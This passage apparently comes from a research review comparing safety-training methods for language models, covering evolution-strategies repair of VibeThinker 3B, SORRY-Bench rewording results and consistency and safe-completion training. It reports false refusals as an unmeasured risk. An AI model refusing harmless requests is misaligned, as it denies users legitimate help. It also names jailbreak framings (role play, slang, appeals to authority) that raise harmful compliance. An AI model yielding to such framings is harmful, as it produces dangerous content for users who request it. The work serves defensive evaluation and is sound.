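No one appears to have published a test of how model spec midtraining affects responses to different grammatical forms. The retraining experiment by Klerings and colleagues would be a good starting point, since safety training on commands alone hardly affected compliance with harmful requests phrased as conditionals. If midtraining on principles lowered that compliance without any conditionals in the safety data, this would be strong evidence that the model had applied the principles to a new form.

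### Restoring safety in VibeThinker 3B

Latif and colleagues tried to repair a small open reasoning model, VibeThinker 3B, after its reasoning training. They used evolution strategies, which improve a model by trial and error. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answered ten requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the replies. The weights then moved towards the changes that had earned higher rewards:

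θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start).

Here θ is the weights, g is the direction computed from the rewards, and α sets the size of each step. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ_start, with a strength set by λ, to protect the model's other abilities.

The training set had only 30 requests, half of them harmless. The reward favoured helpful answers to harmless requests and replies without harmful content to harmful ones. For harmful requests, the final answer counted three times as much as the visible reasoning. Latif and colleagues trained the model with the system prompt mentioned earlier, which names hypothetical, fictional, educational and role-play framings, but removed the prompt for the tests.

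On 200 harmful requests, with eight replies to each, the share of unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, it fell only to 13.8%, a change that could be due to chance. On SORRY-Bench, the fulfilment rates were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain commands | 38.5% | 19.0% |
| Average of 20 rewordings | 29.0% | 14.3% |
| Worst rewording | 58.8% | 23.4% |

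The worst rewording was an appeal to authority before training and slang afterwards. The gap between the worst rewording and the plain commands fell from about 20 points to 4, so the training also helped with reworded requests. Role play was one of the 20 rewordings, so its rate after training was at most 23.4%.

Latif and colleagues list several caveats. The results for plain and reworded requests may come from different decoding or judging settings. They report slang's excess as 5.7 points, but subtraction gives 4.4, and they haven't resolved the discrepancy. They trained only one model with each method, and earlier versions had already been tested on the 200 requests used in the main test. The same judge graded both the training and the main test, though SORRY-Bench's own judge scored the rewordings.

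The most important gap is that they did not measure false refusals. Their check on harmless requests counted a refusal as a safe reply, and 15 of its 32 requests had been used in training. A model that had just become more likely to refuse would also have lower fulfilment rates across all 20 rewordings. The reward for helpful answers makes blanket refusal unlikely, but a smaller increase in refusals is still possible.

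The experiment also can't show whether naming the framings in the system prompt helped. That would require a second run with the same prompt without those words.

### Unseen forms, false refusals and capability

The methods differ in how much they reduce a model's general ability. VibeThinker 3B solved 93.0% of a set of 200 mathematics problems before its safety training and 92.5% afterwards. In the STAIR comparison, deliberative alignment lowered scores on school mathematics by less than one point. The loss also depends on the quality of the reasoning examples. Qwen 2.5 14B's score for general usefulness fell by about half when Pathmanathan and Huang trained it on reasoning from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

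The effect of consistency training on general performance is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU after output training against jailbreaks, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in another experiment in the same paper. If the settings were the same, the training lowered the score by about 5 points. Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% both with and without the training.

Safe-completion training has the best published evidence about its effect on helpfulness, because its controlled comparison included harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. The evidence that a method increases false refusals is clearest for consistency training on outputs, at least when all the training examples are refusals. The reward for safe completions penalizes unnecessary refusals, whereas the consistency loss treats an unnecessary refusal as correct if the model also refused the reference request.

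The evidence is weakest for grammatical forms that the models did not see in training. Irpan and colleagues tested a mix of jailbreaks seen and unseen in training, but did not report separate results for the two. The rewordings that Latif and colleagues used were mostly unlike the plain training requests, but their summary gives no separate rate for questions. No one has published a comparison of commands, questions and conditionals for consistency training, safe-completion training or model spec midtraining.

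To compare these methods, researchers would train a model with each one on the same requests, leave out one grammatical form, and then test harmful and harmless requests in that form. The test should also include pairs such as a command to explain a harmful method and a question about that method's history. A model that follows meaning would refuse the first and answer the second, while a model trained only for consistency might refuse both.
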